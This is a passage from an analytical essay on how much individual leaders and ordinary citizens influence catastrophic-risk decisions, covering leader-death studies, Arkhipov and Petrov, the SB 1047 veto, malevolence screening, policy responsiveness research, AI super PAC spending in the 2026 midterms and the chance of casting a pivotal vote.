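Here σ is the size of the ordinary yearly ups and downs in growth, θ is how strongly a leader's quality affects growth, and ρ is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next one's. The first part reflects luck and the second reflects leadership. The second part is zero if leaders have no effect (θ = 0) or if every successor is just like the previous leader (ρ = 1). The test therefore measures something close to counterfactual influence, not how much power a leader has.

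Changes in growth around leaders' deaths had a variance 31% higher than luck alone would explain. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would make a country about 16% richer after a decade than it would be under an average leader. But luck still has a larger effect than the change of leader. Luck alone would typically change average growth by about 3.8 points, and the change of leader raises this only to about 4.3.

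Jones and Olken found that the deaths of 29 autocrats had a clear effect on economic growth, but they could detect no effect from the deaths of 22 democratic leaders. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in the nine cases where the country had no political parties and undetectable in the 15 where it had some. They found no unusual change in armed conflict after leaders died, but wars are rare enough that a sample of 57 deaths might be too small to detect one.

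In *Hit or Miss?* (2007; journal version 2009), Jones and Olken looked at war more closely by studying assassination attempts. Attempts are more common in a crisis, but whether one succeeds is often luck. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off that would probably have killed him. He left early because bad weather meant he had to take a train instead of flying. The study covers 298 attempts on national leaders since 1875. In 251 of them the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died.

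A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an assassin killed an autocrat than after a failed attempt on one. Killing a democratic leader made no detectable difference to institutions. New wars were about as likely to start whether the leader lived or died. A leader's death seemed to make small conflicts already under way more likely to intensify, and there is weak evidence that it hastened the end of large wars. The result on new wars counts somewhat against the idea that wars start because of particular leaders. But it is an average over 130 years, which can hide a few people who mattered enormously, and nearly all these leaders had no nuclear weapons.

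Deaths in office are rare, so Berry and Fowler developed a method that uses every leader. They measure how much of the variation in growth the leaders' terms appear to explain. They then shuffle the order of each country's leaders, keeping the length of each term, and measure again. Suppose leader A governed for two years with 4% growth, and B governed for one year with 1% growth. The real terms appear to explain all the variation. If the shuffle puts B first, A's two years have 4% and 1% growth, and the terms explain less of it. If leaders made no difference, the real order would explain no more on average than the shuffled ones.

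Data on the mayors of large American cities show why the shuffling is necessary. The mayors' actual terms and randomly shuffled terms both appear to explain 61% of the variation in local employment, so the 61% is not evidence of the mayors' influence.

| Leaders | Outcome | Explained by real terms | Explained by shuffled terms | Estimated share due to leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All national leaders | Economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 24% |
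| Leaders of countries that were always autocracies | Economic growth | 17.6% | 14.9% | 23% |
| Leaders of countries that were always democracies | Economic growth | 38.9% | 39.1% | None |
| US state governors | Property crime | 18.2% | 16.6% | 18% |
| US mayors | Employment | 60.8% | 60.6% | 7%, easily due to chance |
| Chief executives of large US companies | Return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | None |

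The estimated share is larger than the gap between the two middle columns because Berry and Fowler used simulations to correct for shuffled terms that still partly overlap with the real ones. Their estimate of how much a good national leader adds to growth is almost the same as Jones and Olken's, which is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses.

More surprisingly, in data on nearly 600 companies, chief executives made a statistically significant difference to only one of nine outcomes, the amount of cash the company held. Even if chief executives made no difference, there would be a 37% chance of at least one significant result in nine independent tests. Competition may leave chief executives little choice, or boards may hire people who perform similarly, in which case a random person in the job could do far worse. None of the nine outcomes resembles a decision to release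 a dangerous AI model, and several heads of AI companies are founders, who didn't get the job through ordinary hiring.

### Why autocrats seem to matter more

One explanation is that legislatures, courts and parties stop democratic leaders from doing anything very unusual. Another is that elections filter out unusual people, so one democratic leader is much like the next. Under either explanation, changing the leader makes little difference in ordinary times. But if a reckless person won an election anyway, they could do a lot of harm under the second explanation and not much under the first.

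The process of selecting a president is nearly the only safeguard on an American nuclear launch, since nobody can legally veto the president's order. The president has about as much freedom here as an autocrat in a country without political parties. Evidence that democratic leaders make little difference to economic growth is therefore a poor guide to how much the president matters in a nuclear launch. It is a better guide to climate policy, which usually needs legislators' agreement and has to survive in court.

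Some evidence challenges the view that autocrats matter more. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated each leader's effect on economic growth separately. According to Berry and Fowler's summary, they found that these effects varied at least as much between leaders in democracies as in autocracies. They also found few individual leaders whose effect they could distinguish from luck.

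It is hard to choose a safe leader by looking at past records. Berry and Fowler couldn't show from a coach's first four seasons alone that any coach in America's National Football League was better than average, even though football has frequent games with clear results. A president may face one serious nuclear crisis or none, so voters can learn very little from their having avoided nuclear war so far.

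### Arkhipov and Petrov

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The American crews didn't know it had a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board the submarine, the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to get the torpedo ready. In the popular version of the story, three officers had to agree to fire it, and Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, saved the world by being the only one to refuse.

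The evidence for a lone refusal is weak. Orlov told his story decades later, and other submariners have disputed parts of it. Even in Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down and decided to surface after talking to both Arkhipov and the political officer. In his own 1997 account, Arkhipov placed the danger after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it and a captain could have mistaken this for an attack.

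Two other Soviet submarines with nuclear torpedoes also surfaced under American pursuit in the next few days, and neither fired, even though Arkhipov wasn't aboard. This suggests that most captains in Savitsky's position would have held back, though the crisis had eased by then. Arkhipov may well have calmed a frightened Savitsky, but it isn't clear that Savitsky would have fired without him. It also isn't certain that one nuclear torpedo fired at sea would have led to a general nuclear war.

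Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983 when satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and because ground radar showed nothing. He was right. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines.

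Petrov had no power to launch anything. If he had reported the warning as real, several people above him would have had to believe it, and some specialists on Soviet forces doubt that they would have acted without radar confirmation. But relations with the United States were terrible. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the leadership feared a surprise attack. Petrov may have been right that his colleagues, who unlike him had a purely military education, would have passed the warning on as real, but he was not a neutral judge of that.

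Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 50% chance another officer in Petrov's place would have reported the false alarm as a real attack, and a 2% chance that Soviet leaders would then have launched. Petrov then lowered the probability of war by one percentage point. If the war would have killed 200 million people, he prevented two million expected deaths. His decision could therefore have been one of the most valuable of the century even if war was unlikely without him.

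The best-known stories also give a biased picture of how unusual such people are, because warnings that several people checked and dismissed get less attention. In 1979 and 1980, American computers wrongly showed large Soviet attacks, and different duty teams identified both errors within minutes. Scepticism about a sudden warning may be fairly common among people who do this job, at least when a second set of sensors shows nothing.

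### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities. The bill would have required companies to write safety plans for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, to be able to shut those models down, and to hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by whether they were used for something risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

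Newsom had direct control. Legislators could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but they hadn't overridden any governor in more than forty years.

His counterfactual influence is harder to judge. Large AI companies and several members of Congress from his own party opposed the bill, and they would have pressured any Democratic governor. But governors don't simply do what their party wants. Berry and Fowler found that individual governors affected their states' revenue and property crime, and that differences between Democrats and Republicans didn't explain these effects. Another Democrat might well have signed the bill.

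In 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents but doesn't require outside audits. If another governor would have signed SB 1047, California got a weaker law a year later because Newsom held the office. Nobody knows how well the stronger law would have worked, so it's unclear how much this changed the risk of catastrophe.

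### Malevolent leaders

Even if most leaders are interchangeable, a few may be much more dangerous than anyone likely to replace them. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. They are worried about the few people who would take pleasure in watching torture, or kill former friends just to keep power, rather than the many who are slightly manipulative or enjoy a rival's bad luck. They think such people often reach positions of power, make international conflicts worse, and could do lasting harm to humanity if they controlled advanced AI.

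This argument relies on cases chosen because a catastrophe occurred. To find out how much danger malevolent leaders add, researchers would also need to count the malevolent leaders who caused no catastrophe, and the catastrophes that more ordinary leaders caused, such as the First World War. It is also circular to infer from the killings that Stalin was a sadist and then explain the killings by his sadism. Selfish leaders also usually want to live, which gives them a reason to avoid nuclear war. Mao's policies killed tens of millions of Chinese people, but he never used nuclear weapons in the twelve years he had them. Malevolence may therefore be a bigger cause of tyranny than of nuclear war.

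Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests of malevolence that people can't easily cheat, so that organisations could screen candidates for powerful positions. The later article *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* suggests using such tests when hiring, before promotions or in regular reviews, either as one factor among others or with a strict cutoff.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and that a test cutoff excludes 80% of them but also 10% of everyone else. It would exclude 40 malevolent people and 95 harmless ones. Only 10 of the remaining 865 candidates would be malevolent, so the malevolent share would fall from 5% to about 1.2%. That is a large improvement for a position with direct control over something catastrophic, but about 70% of the people excluded would be excluded wrongly.

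A real test might be worse at catching the people who could do the most harm. *Reimagining malevolence* notes that many measures of psychopathy treat impulsiveness as a key feature, although a patient psychopath may do more harm in the long run. Impulsive psychopaths are more likely to end up in prison than in government. *What is malevolence?* adds that people with these traits can also have moral convictions, which makes them harder to recognise. A sincere fanatic might even pass the test, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the worst futures may come from fanatics who control an AI that does exactly what they want.

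Screening also needs someone with the authority to impose it. The United States screens military staff who handle nuclear weapons for reliability, but it doesn't screen the president, who would order their use. A dictator who seizes power in a coup bypasses any screening of candidates, and a government that could disqualify candidates as malevolent would be tempted to use that power against its opponents. Screening therefore seems more practical for laboratories with dangerous pathogens and for senior staff at AI companies than for heads of state. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours says that working on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than on its top priorities.

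If Luke Kemp is right that hierarchies promote ruthless people, screening has an advantage over removing a bad leader because it changes the pool of possible replacements.

### When the individual matters most

Who holds the position matters more when deadlines are short, because there is no time for colleagues to object or for better information to arrive. Two officers who would agree about a warning after an hour might well disagree after two minutes.

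Who leads also matters more when fewer people can veto the decision. Suppose that 10% of possible leaders would order a reckless attack. If the leader decides alone, replacing a random leader with one who never would lowers the risk by ten percentage points. If two other people from the same pool must also agree, and all three judge independently, the risk is only 0.1%, so the same replacement lowers it by just 0.1 percentage points. Adding vetoes is therefore a substitute for finding better leaders, and it doesn't require knowing who they are.

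Who holds the position matters more when there is little precedent, because rules and plans make different people act alike. Truman inherited plans to use the bomb, while Kennedy had no settled plan for Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended air strikes, but he chose a naval blockade. The first leaders to decide whether an AI system may design its own successors will also have little precedent, though they will usually have more time than Petrov did.

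Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings, so historians know what several of the people around him would have done. More evidence of this kind would help settle how much individuals matter. If a vice president or deputy nearly always recommends what the leader then chooses, the leader probably has little counterfactual influence. Soviet records of what Petrov's superiors did with his report would also help.

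Researchers could also put a hundred former officials through the same simulated crisis, one at a time. If 95 made the same choice, the position would matter more than the person, and if they split evenly, the person would matter a great deal. The officials may take more risks because they know nobody will die, but this affects their average choice more than how much they disagree. AI companies could collect better evidence than any simulation provides by recording what each senior person recommends before every major release.

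## Do governments act on what ordinary people want?

The test ban and the Nuclear Freeze show that public pressure can change government policy, but a few famous campaigns are poor evidence of how often it does. Political scientists have looked for a more general answer by comparing thousands of opinion polls with what governments did afterwards.

### Average citizens and the affluent

The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, researchers checked whether the government made the change within four years.

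Gilens and Page used the answers from different income groups to estimate how many people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income favoured each change. They called the first group "average citizens" and the second "economic elites". These elites were well off but not extremely rich, with a household income of about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. To measure organised interests, they counted how many of 43 powerful lobby groups were for or against each change, giving more weight to groups that felt strongly.

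They then used regression, a method that estimates how closely an outcome follows one factor while holding others constant. The table shows their results, which Bashir (2015) reprints. A larger number means policy followed the group's wishes more closely.

| Whose wishes | Each group considered alone | All three considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
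| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem to have a lot of influence when the model includes only them, but almost none when it also includes affluent people and interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and that they get what they want mostly when affluent people want it too. Several news outlets reported that the United States was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page hadn't said that.

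Even if the finding is correct, it gives little support to the claim that a few decision-makers determine the outcome of global catastrophic risks. The richest tenth of Americans is more than 30 million people, and nearly all of them have as little say over a missile launch as anyone else.

#### How often do the rich and the middle disagree?

Affluent and average Americans usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell which group the government is responding to. Across the 1,779 questions, the two groups' support has a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Gilens and Page thought survey errors explained part of this and adjusted the correlation to 0.78, which is still high.

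Bashir tested whether their method could cope with such similar groups by applying it to artificial data in which average citizens had about half as much influence as the elites. In more than 20% of his trials, the method wrongly found that average citizens had practically no influence. He also calculated that a true value of 0.03 for average citizens was about 2.5 times as likely as a value of about 0.4 to produce the published result, so the evidence only weakly favours almost no influence over considerable influence. Gilens replied in 2016 that the criticism was misplaced.

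Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the Rich Win?* used the same data but looked only at the 185 proposals (10.4% of the total) on which most rich people and most middle-income people took opposite sides. The rich got their way on 98 of these (53%) and middle-income people on 87 (47%), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The middle's near-equal win rate overstates its influence, because most proposals fail whoever supports them, and when the two groups disagreed, the middle was more often the one opposed to the change. In 67 of its 87 wins, the middle opposed a proposal that wasn't adopted. If the government had ignored both groups and adopted about a third of the 185 proposals at random, the middle would have won around 53% of the time.

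A better test is to compare how often proposals passed with each combination of supporters. The first three adoption rates below come from Bashir and from Branham and colleagues, and the last can be calculated from the total number of proposals adopted.

| Who favoured the change | Number of proposals | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 616 | 23% |
| Only the middle | 78 | 26% |
| Only the rich | 107 | 37% |
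| Both groups | 978 | About 39% |

Proposals that only the rich favoured passed 14 percentage points more often than those that neither the rich nor the middle favoured. For proposals that only the middle favoured, the difference was 3 points. These differences are much closer to what Gilens and Page claimed than the 53% to 47% split suggests. But with only 78 such proposals, the true difference for the middle could be zero or more than 10 points.

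These figures also don't show that rich people's wishes caused the results. Senior officials are mostly well paid and well educated, so they may share the opinions of the affluent without listening to them. The data also contain a lot of repetition. According to Bashir, at least nine questions about NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, count as separate victories for the rich. Gilens and Page's full model explains only about 7% of the variation in whether policies pass, so the preferences of these groups leave most of it unexplained.

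#### Getting what you want by coincidence

Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, explains how average citizens could do fairly well even if politicians ignored them. In a hypothetical example, 60% of affluent people want more school funding and 40% want a higher minimum wage, compared with 72% and 52% of middle-income people. The groups differ by 12 points on each policy, but both prefer school funding, so a politician with time for only one policy would choose it whichever group they were trying to please. In the real data, the groups' preferences correlate at 0.68 even on issues where they differ by more than 10 points. Enns concludes that policy ends up about where it would be if politicians followed middle-income people and ignored the affluent.

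Gilens has called this kind of representation a "pale, counterfeit, simulacrum of democracy". Enns asks whether people get what they want, whereas Gilens asks whether they would still get it if richer people wanted something else.

People at every income want to avoid a nuclear war, but their interests differ over AI. People who own shares in AI companies gain the most from fast development, while everyone is exposed to the danger. If Gilens is right, average citizens who want AI companies to slow down can expect to have little influence on policy, however many of them there are, until some better-off people agree with them.

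Enns also found that strong Democrats and strong Republicans disagree with each other much more than rich and middle-income people do, so which party is in power may matter more than which income group is larger.

#### Other countries

The most systematic review of this research, *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021), combines 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. It finds that policy follows the preferences of the rich more closely overall, but results differ widely between studies, and much of the difference depends on the statistical method. Studies that put several income groups into one model find big gaps between them, as Gilens and Page did, while studies that analyse each group separately find much smaller ones.

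The United States doesn't seem to be unusually bad. The review found wider gaps in other rich democracies. WealthPol's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?* summarizes the same work but describes the American and European gaps as about equal.

Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, followed about 3,000 proposals in 30 European countries over nearly forty years. Policy matched the wishes of the richest fifth best and those of the poorest fifth worst, but the gap was fairly small. They found no systematic evidence that it was wider in countries with more inequality, weaker limits on campaign money, fewer union members or lower turnout. The study therefore gives little reason to think that limiting political donations would make governments listen to everyone equally, though such limits may be a good idea for other reasons.

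### Experiments on legislators

Polls and policies can be correlated for many reasons, so some researchers have changed what legislators hear and then tracked how they vote. For *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Daniel Bergan worked with groups that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire and randomly chose which state legislators their supporters would email. The emails raised support for the bill by an estimated 20 percentage points or so.

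Bergan and Richard Cole ran a similar experiment with phone calls in *Call Your Legislator* (2015). They randomly assigned each of the 148 members of Michigan's legislature either to receive calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill or to receive no such calls. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested whether information, rather than pressure, changes legislators' votes. In 2008 the governor of New Mexico wanted to give taxpayers a one-off rebate. Butler and Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 residents about the plan, then sent district results to a randomly chosen half of the 70 state House members. Those members were much more likely than the others to vote as their districts wanted. The effect came mainly from districts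 where the rebate was less popular, which suggests that some legislators had overestimated how much their voters liked it.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wonders whether it is worth writing to a politician, but the true effects are probably smaller than the published ones. The samples are small, so chance alone could easily shift the gap between two groups by five points or more in a study of 148 legislators. Journals are also more likely to publish a study that finds a large effect than one that finds nothing.

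A much larger experiment was less successful. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to look at an online summary of opinion in their districts. Only 11% did, and those who looked were no better at judging what their constituents thought. Butler and Nickerson may have had more success because they gave legislators one relevant fact just before a vote.

### Protests and the weather

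The effect of a protest is hard to measure because people protest most where opinion is already moving their way. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009, and far fewer people came where it rained. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and three colleagues used this to address the problem, comparing places that had rain that day with places that were just as likely to have rain but stayed dry.

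Places where the weather was dry during the rallies had a stronger local movement afterwards and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Each extra protester led to an estimated seven to fourteen extra Republican votes. Members of Congress from districts with large rallies also voted more conservatively. The rallies therefore seem to have won people over, since opinions that voters already held would have affected the election whether or not it rained.

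One weakness of the study is that it has fewer independent comparisons than counties, because a single storm affects many neighbouring counties at once. The Tea Party also had a lot of sympathetic television coverage and a major party ready to turn its anger into votes, advantages that most protesters lack. People protesting about engineered pandemics would have no obvious party to vote for.

### What carries over to catastrophic risks

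Many decisions about catastrophic risks, such as how many days an AI company should wait before using a new model to build the next one, are harder to understand than smoking, bullying or tax rebates. Hardly any constituents have an opinion on that question, so there is no district opinion to show a legislator. A few messages might have more effect on such questions, because the legislator hasn't decided either. But the companies concerned will have lobbyists in the building every week, while constituents may write only once.

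If obscurity helped the rich, the gap in influence should be wider on specific policies than on broad ones, but the systematic review found no significant difference. However, polling companies rarely ask about very obscure decisions, so these studies mostly leave them out.

The size of the legislature matters too. New Hampshire's House has 400 members, one for about every 3,500 people, so a dozen emails on one subject may be a lot of mail. A member of the US House of Representatives has around 760,000 constituents and staff who handle the mail. Messages probably have less effect there, though nobody has repeated Bergan's experiments on a major vote in Congress.

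Changing some legislators' votes changes the law only when the vote would otherwise be close. Suppose a bill needs 56 votes in a chamber of 110, and calls to every member would raise support by 12 percentage points, or about 13 votes. The calls would pass a bill that otherwise had 50 votes, but not one that had 40. A bill that had 70 would pass without them.

The evidence applies least well to international and executive decisions. None of the legislators in these experiments was negotiating a treaty, deciding which chips to sell to China or responding to a missile warning. Foreign aid suggests that governments are freer to ignore voters on foreign policy than on domestic policy. Bashir notes that middle-income Americans often oppose aid much more than affluent ones do, but governments keep giving it because it serves their foreign policy. Legislators have some control over such decisions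 through budgets and treaty approval, and constituents' messages are most likely to matter there.

### The 2026 midterms

The American elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent large sums. Most of the money came through *super PACs*, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The table shows the results for the two main networks, as NDTV Profit reported them a few days after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

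| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Stricter regulation of AI | Light regulation, set nationally |
| Backers | Dario Amodei, Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |

Other reports give very different totals, mainly because they count different things. The two networks' figures add up to at least $117 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*, puts all AI super PAC spending at $79 million, based on a tracker run by the writer Molly White. That figure covers 68 House and Senate seats, so it leaves out, for example, the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. Public First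 reported its own total, which may include other campaigning.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives the largest total, but that includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry, whose biggest network alone spent $166 million. The smallest total, $50.7 million in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), covers only what the two AI networks spent in the primaries, the earlier elections in which parties choose their candidates.

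#### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future's 85% win rate doesn't show that its money worked. A group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 97% chance of winning, and eight who each had a 50% chance, should expect about 43 winners out of 48 even if its money made no difference. Leading the Future had 41. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

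Donors have good reasons to give money to a candidate who is bound to win, even though it doesn't change who gets elected. White says that groups that do this want to buy or reward loyalty and to improve their win rates. The money may also get donors a hearing with the winner later.

White's *Election results* examines spending by crypto and AI groups on the primaries for 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of the 88 (91%), but only 72% of their money went to the winning side, because they spent the largest sums on races they could lose.

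Claims that the industry was humiliated in November need the same care. White found that the side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races news organisations called. It had spent $74.7 million on the losers, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on a single Senate race in Ohio.

The national swing makes all of these results harder to interpret. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans whom either AI network had backed in the closest races lost. Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in his primary in one Alabama district, but he then lost to a Democrat even though the district's new boundaries favoured his party.

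#### Bores and Graham

Alex Bores, a state legislator, co-wrote New York's main AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He lost the Democratic primary for Congress in June, after Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

Bores's loss doesn't show that the AI industry can end the career of anyone who regulates it. The side that supported him spent nearly twice as much as the side that opposed him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The attack on Bores may still have frightened other legislators away from proposing AI regulation, but we can't tell that from the election result.

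The attack also cost Leading the Future a planned donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew because OpenAI employees objected so strongly, according to NDTV Profit. This is a small example of Gene Sharp's point that leaders depend on other people, although Brockman had already given the same amount earlier in the year.

In November Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate. Reports of what it spent on her range from just under $4.1 million to $4.8 million, perhaps because they include different committees or filings. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", evidently thinking that links to AI would hurt Graham. Andrews won in a state that usually elects Republicans. But Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas, Iowa and Kansas that night, so Graham might have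 lost even without the AI money or the argument about data centres.

#### What were voters angry about?

Two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. We can't tell from the question what harm they had in mind, which might have been anything from lost jobs, fraud or children talking to chatbots to the end of humanity.

Their votes on local questions were more specific. NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted to restrict data centres, and Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The two counts probably cover slightly different sets of votes, but both show overwhelming opposition. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits this anger with helping the Democrats. People who live near data centres tend to complain about electricity bills, water and noise, and a company can meet those complaints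 by building somewhere else, without making its models safer.

Some politicians did connect the two. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, talked in his victory speech about tech titans who build bunkers while warning of human extinction. A movement against data centres could also slow AI development if it spread to enough places. But legislators can satisfy most of these voters with rules about where data centres can be built, much as the 1963 test ban calmed the public without ending nuclear tests.

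#### What the winners can do

The new Congress will include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Both had help from Public First. They may have more influence than their two votes alone would give them, because they know the subject well enough to draft bills and explain them to colleagues.

Campaign spending hasn't reliably bought opposition to AI rules. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then endorsed the kind of state AI rules its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, wants federal "guardrails" for AI. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be much more afraid of voters than of pro-AI spending.

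But opponents of regulation have an easier task. A law needs a majority in the House, normally 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Opponents need to block it at only one of these stages, and they can also offer to let a weak bill through in place of a strong one. The same advantage helped the middle win so often in Branham and colleagues' data, but here the public wants the change and the industry is defending the status quo.

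### What would settle the question

Gilens's data end in 2002 and include almost nothing on AI or engineered pandemics. Researchers could build a new collection by listing proposals on catastrophic risks before anyone knows whether they will be adopted, recording what the public, the affluent and the affected companies want, and checking the outcomes four years later. To distinguish reliably between an adoption rate of 25% and one of 35%, they would need about 330 proposals in each group they compare. Congress considers far fewer than that, but American states consider hundreds of AI bills a year, so the states are a better place to start.

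Researchers could also repeat the Michigan experiment with AI bills in several states at once. Some legislators would get calls about an easily understood rule, such as limits on chatbots for children, and others about a technical one, such as outside audits of AI models. If the calls worked equally well for both, campaigners would have much less reason to worry that the public can't influence obscure decisions. Researchers should follow the bills to the end, because a legislator can help remove the important parts of a popular bill and then vote for it.

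The new Congress will provide a rougher test of whether local anger leads to wider regulation of AI. Members whose voters fought data centres have a reason to look tough on AI. Local anger will have had that wider effect if these members support audits and limits on dangerous models more than similar members elsewhere do, but not if they support only restrictions on buildings. To find out whether Leading the Future's money changed how its candidates vote, researchers would have to compare their votes with what they said before they received the money, since the group presumably chose people who already agreed with it.

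Experiments of this kind cannot examine decisions that governments make in secret, which historians can study only after governments release the minutes.

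## How much can one person expect to change?

The Michigan experiment measured how much phone calls changed legislators' votes. To know how much good a call did, the caller would also need to know whether one legislator's vote was likely to decide the result, and how much the bill would reduce the danger.

### The calculation

An estimate of one person's marginal impact needs three numbers for every decision-maker whom that person might influence:

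expected change in risk = Σ pᵢ × cᵢ × rᵢ

For decision-maker i, p is the chance of being pivotal, c is the chance that the campaigner changes the decision-maker's choice, and r is how much the different result would change the probability of a catastrophe. The symbol Σ means adding up the products for all decision-makers.

In an example with invented numbers, a resident phones five state legislators about a bill to make laboratories safer. Each legislator has a 4% chance of casting the deciding vote, and each call has a 0.5% chance of changing the legislator's mind. The law would lower the probability of a pandemic by 1 in 100,000. Multiplied together and summed over the five legislators, these figures mean the calls lower the probability of a pandemic by 1 in 100 million. If the pandemic would kill 10 million people, the calls save a tenth of a life in expectation, for perhaps half an hour's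 work.

Both c and r are easy to overestimate. A legislator can most easily please a caller when the bill is certain to pass or fail anyway, so c should be the chance of changing the legislator's vote when the result is close. The estimate of r has to allow for what happens after the law passes. The law reduces the risk by less if the next legislature repeals it or the laboratory moves to another state.

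Adding up the products works only for someone who is unlikely to change several decisions at once. A lobbyist who can change twenty votes at once should compare the overall outcome with and without the lobbying.

### One ruler or 101 voters

A hypothetical country of 101 people has to choose between a safe policy and a dangerous one. If one person rules alone, that person is always pivotal and nobody else ever is, so the 101 chances of being pivotal add up to 1. If everyone votes, and each person is equally likely to choose either policy, a voter is pivotal only when the other 100 split 50–50. That happens about 8% of the time, so the 101 chances add up to about 8.

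People's chances of being pivotal can add up to more than 1 because several people can be pivotal at once. The vote has about a 16% chance of ending 51–50, in which case any of the 51 people on the winning side could have reversed it. Total influence is therefore not fixed. Moving from one ruler to a vote lowers the ruler's chance of being pivotal by 92 percentage points and raises it by 8 points for each of 100 other people.

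If a public awareness campaign raised each person's chance of choosing the safe policy from 50% to 51%, the chance that the country chooses safety would rise by one percentage point under the ruler and by about eight under the vote. But someone who can talk to only one person would do about twelve times as much good by talking to the ruler as to a voter. Concentrating power therefore increases the influence of people who can reach the ruler and reduces the influence of nearly everyone else.

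The total of 8 also depends on the vote being close. The table shows how fast it falls when voters lean towards one side.

| Each voter's chance of choosing the more popular policy | Chance that a given voter is pivotal | Total for all 101 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 8 |
| 55% | 5% | 4.9 |
| 60% | 1% | 1 |
| 70% | 0.001% | 0.001 |

If each voter has a 70% chance of choosing the same policy, a single voter has almost no chance of changing the result. The voters still decide it together, and a campaign that changed many of their votes could change the result.

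### The chance of deciding an election

About 131 million Americans voted for president in 2008. If they had all voted by coin toss in a single national count, each would have had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of casting the deciding vote. Real voters respond to the same news and candidates, so a near-tie is much less likely.

In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used state polls to make a more realistic estimate a week before the presidential election. They multiplied the probability that a voter's state would be necessary to win the electoral college by the probability that the state's vote would be tied in that case. The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

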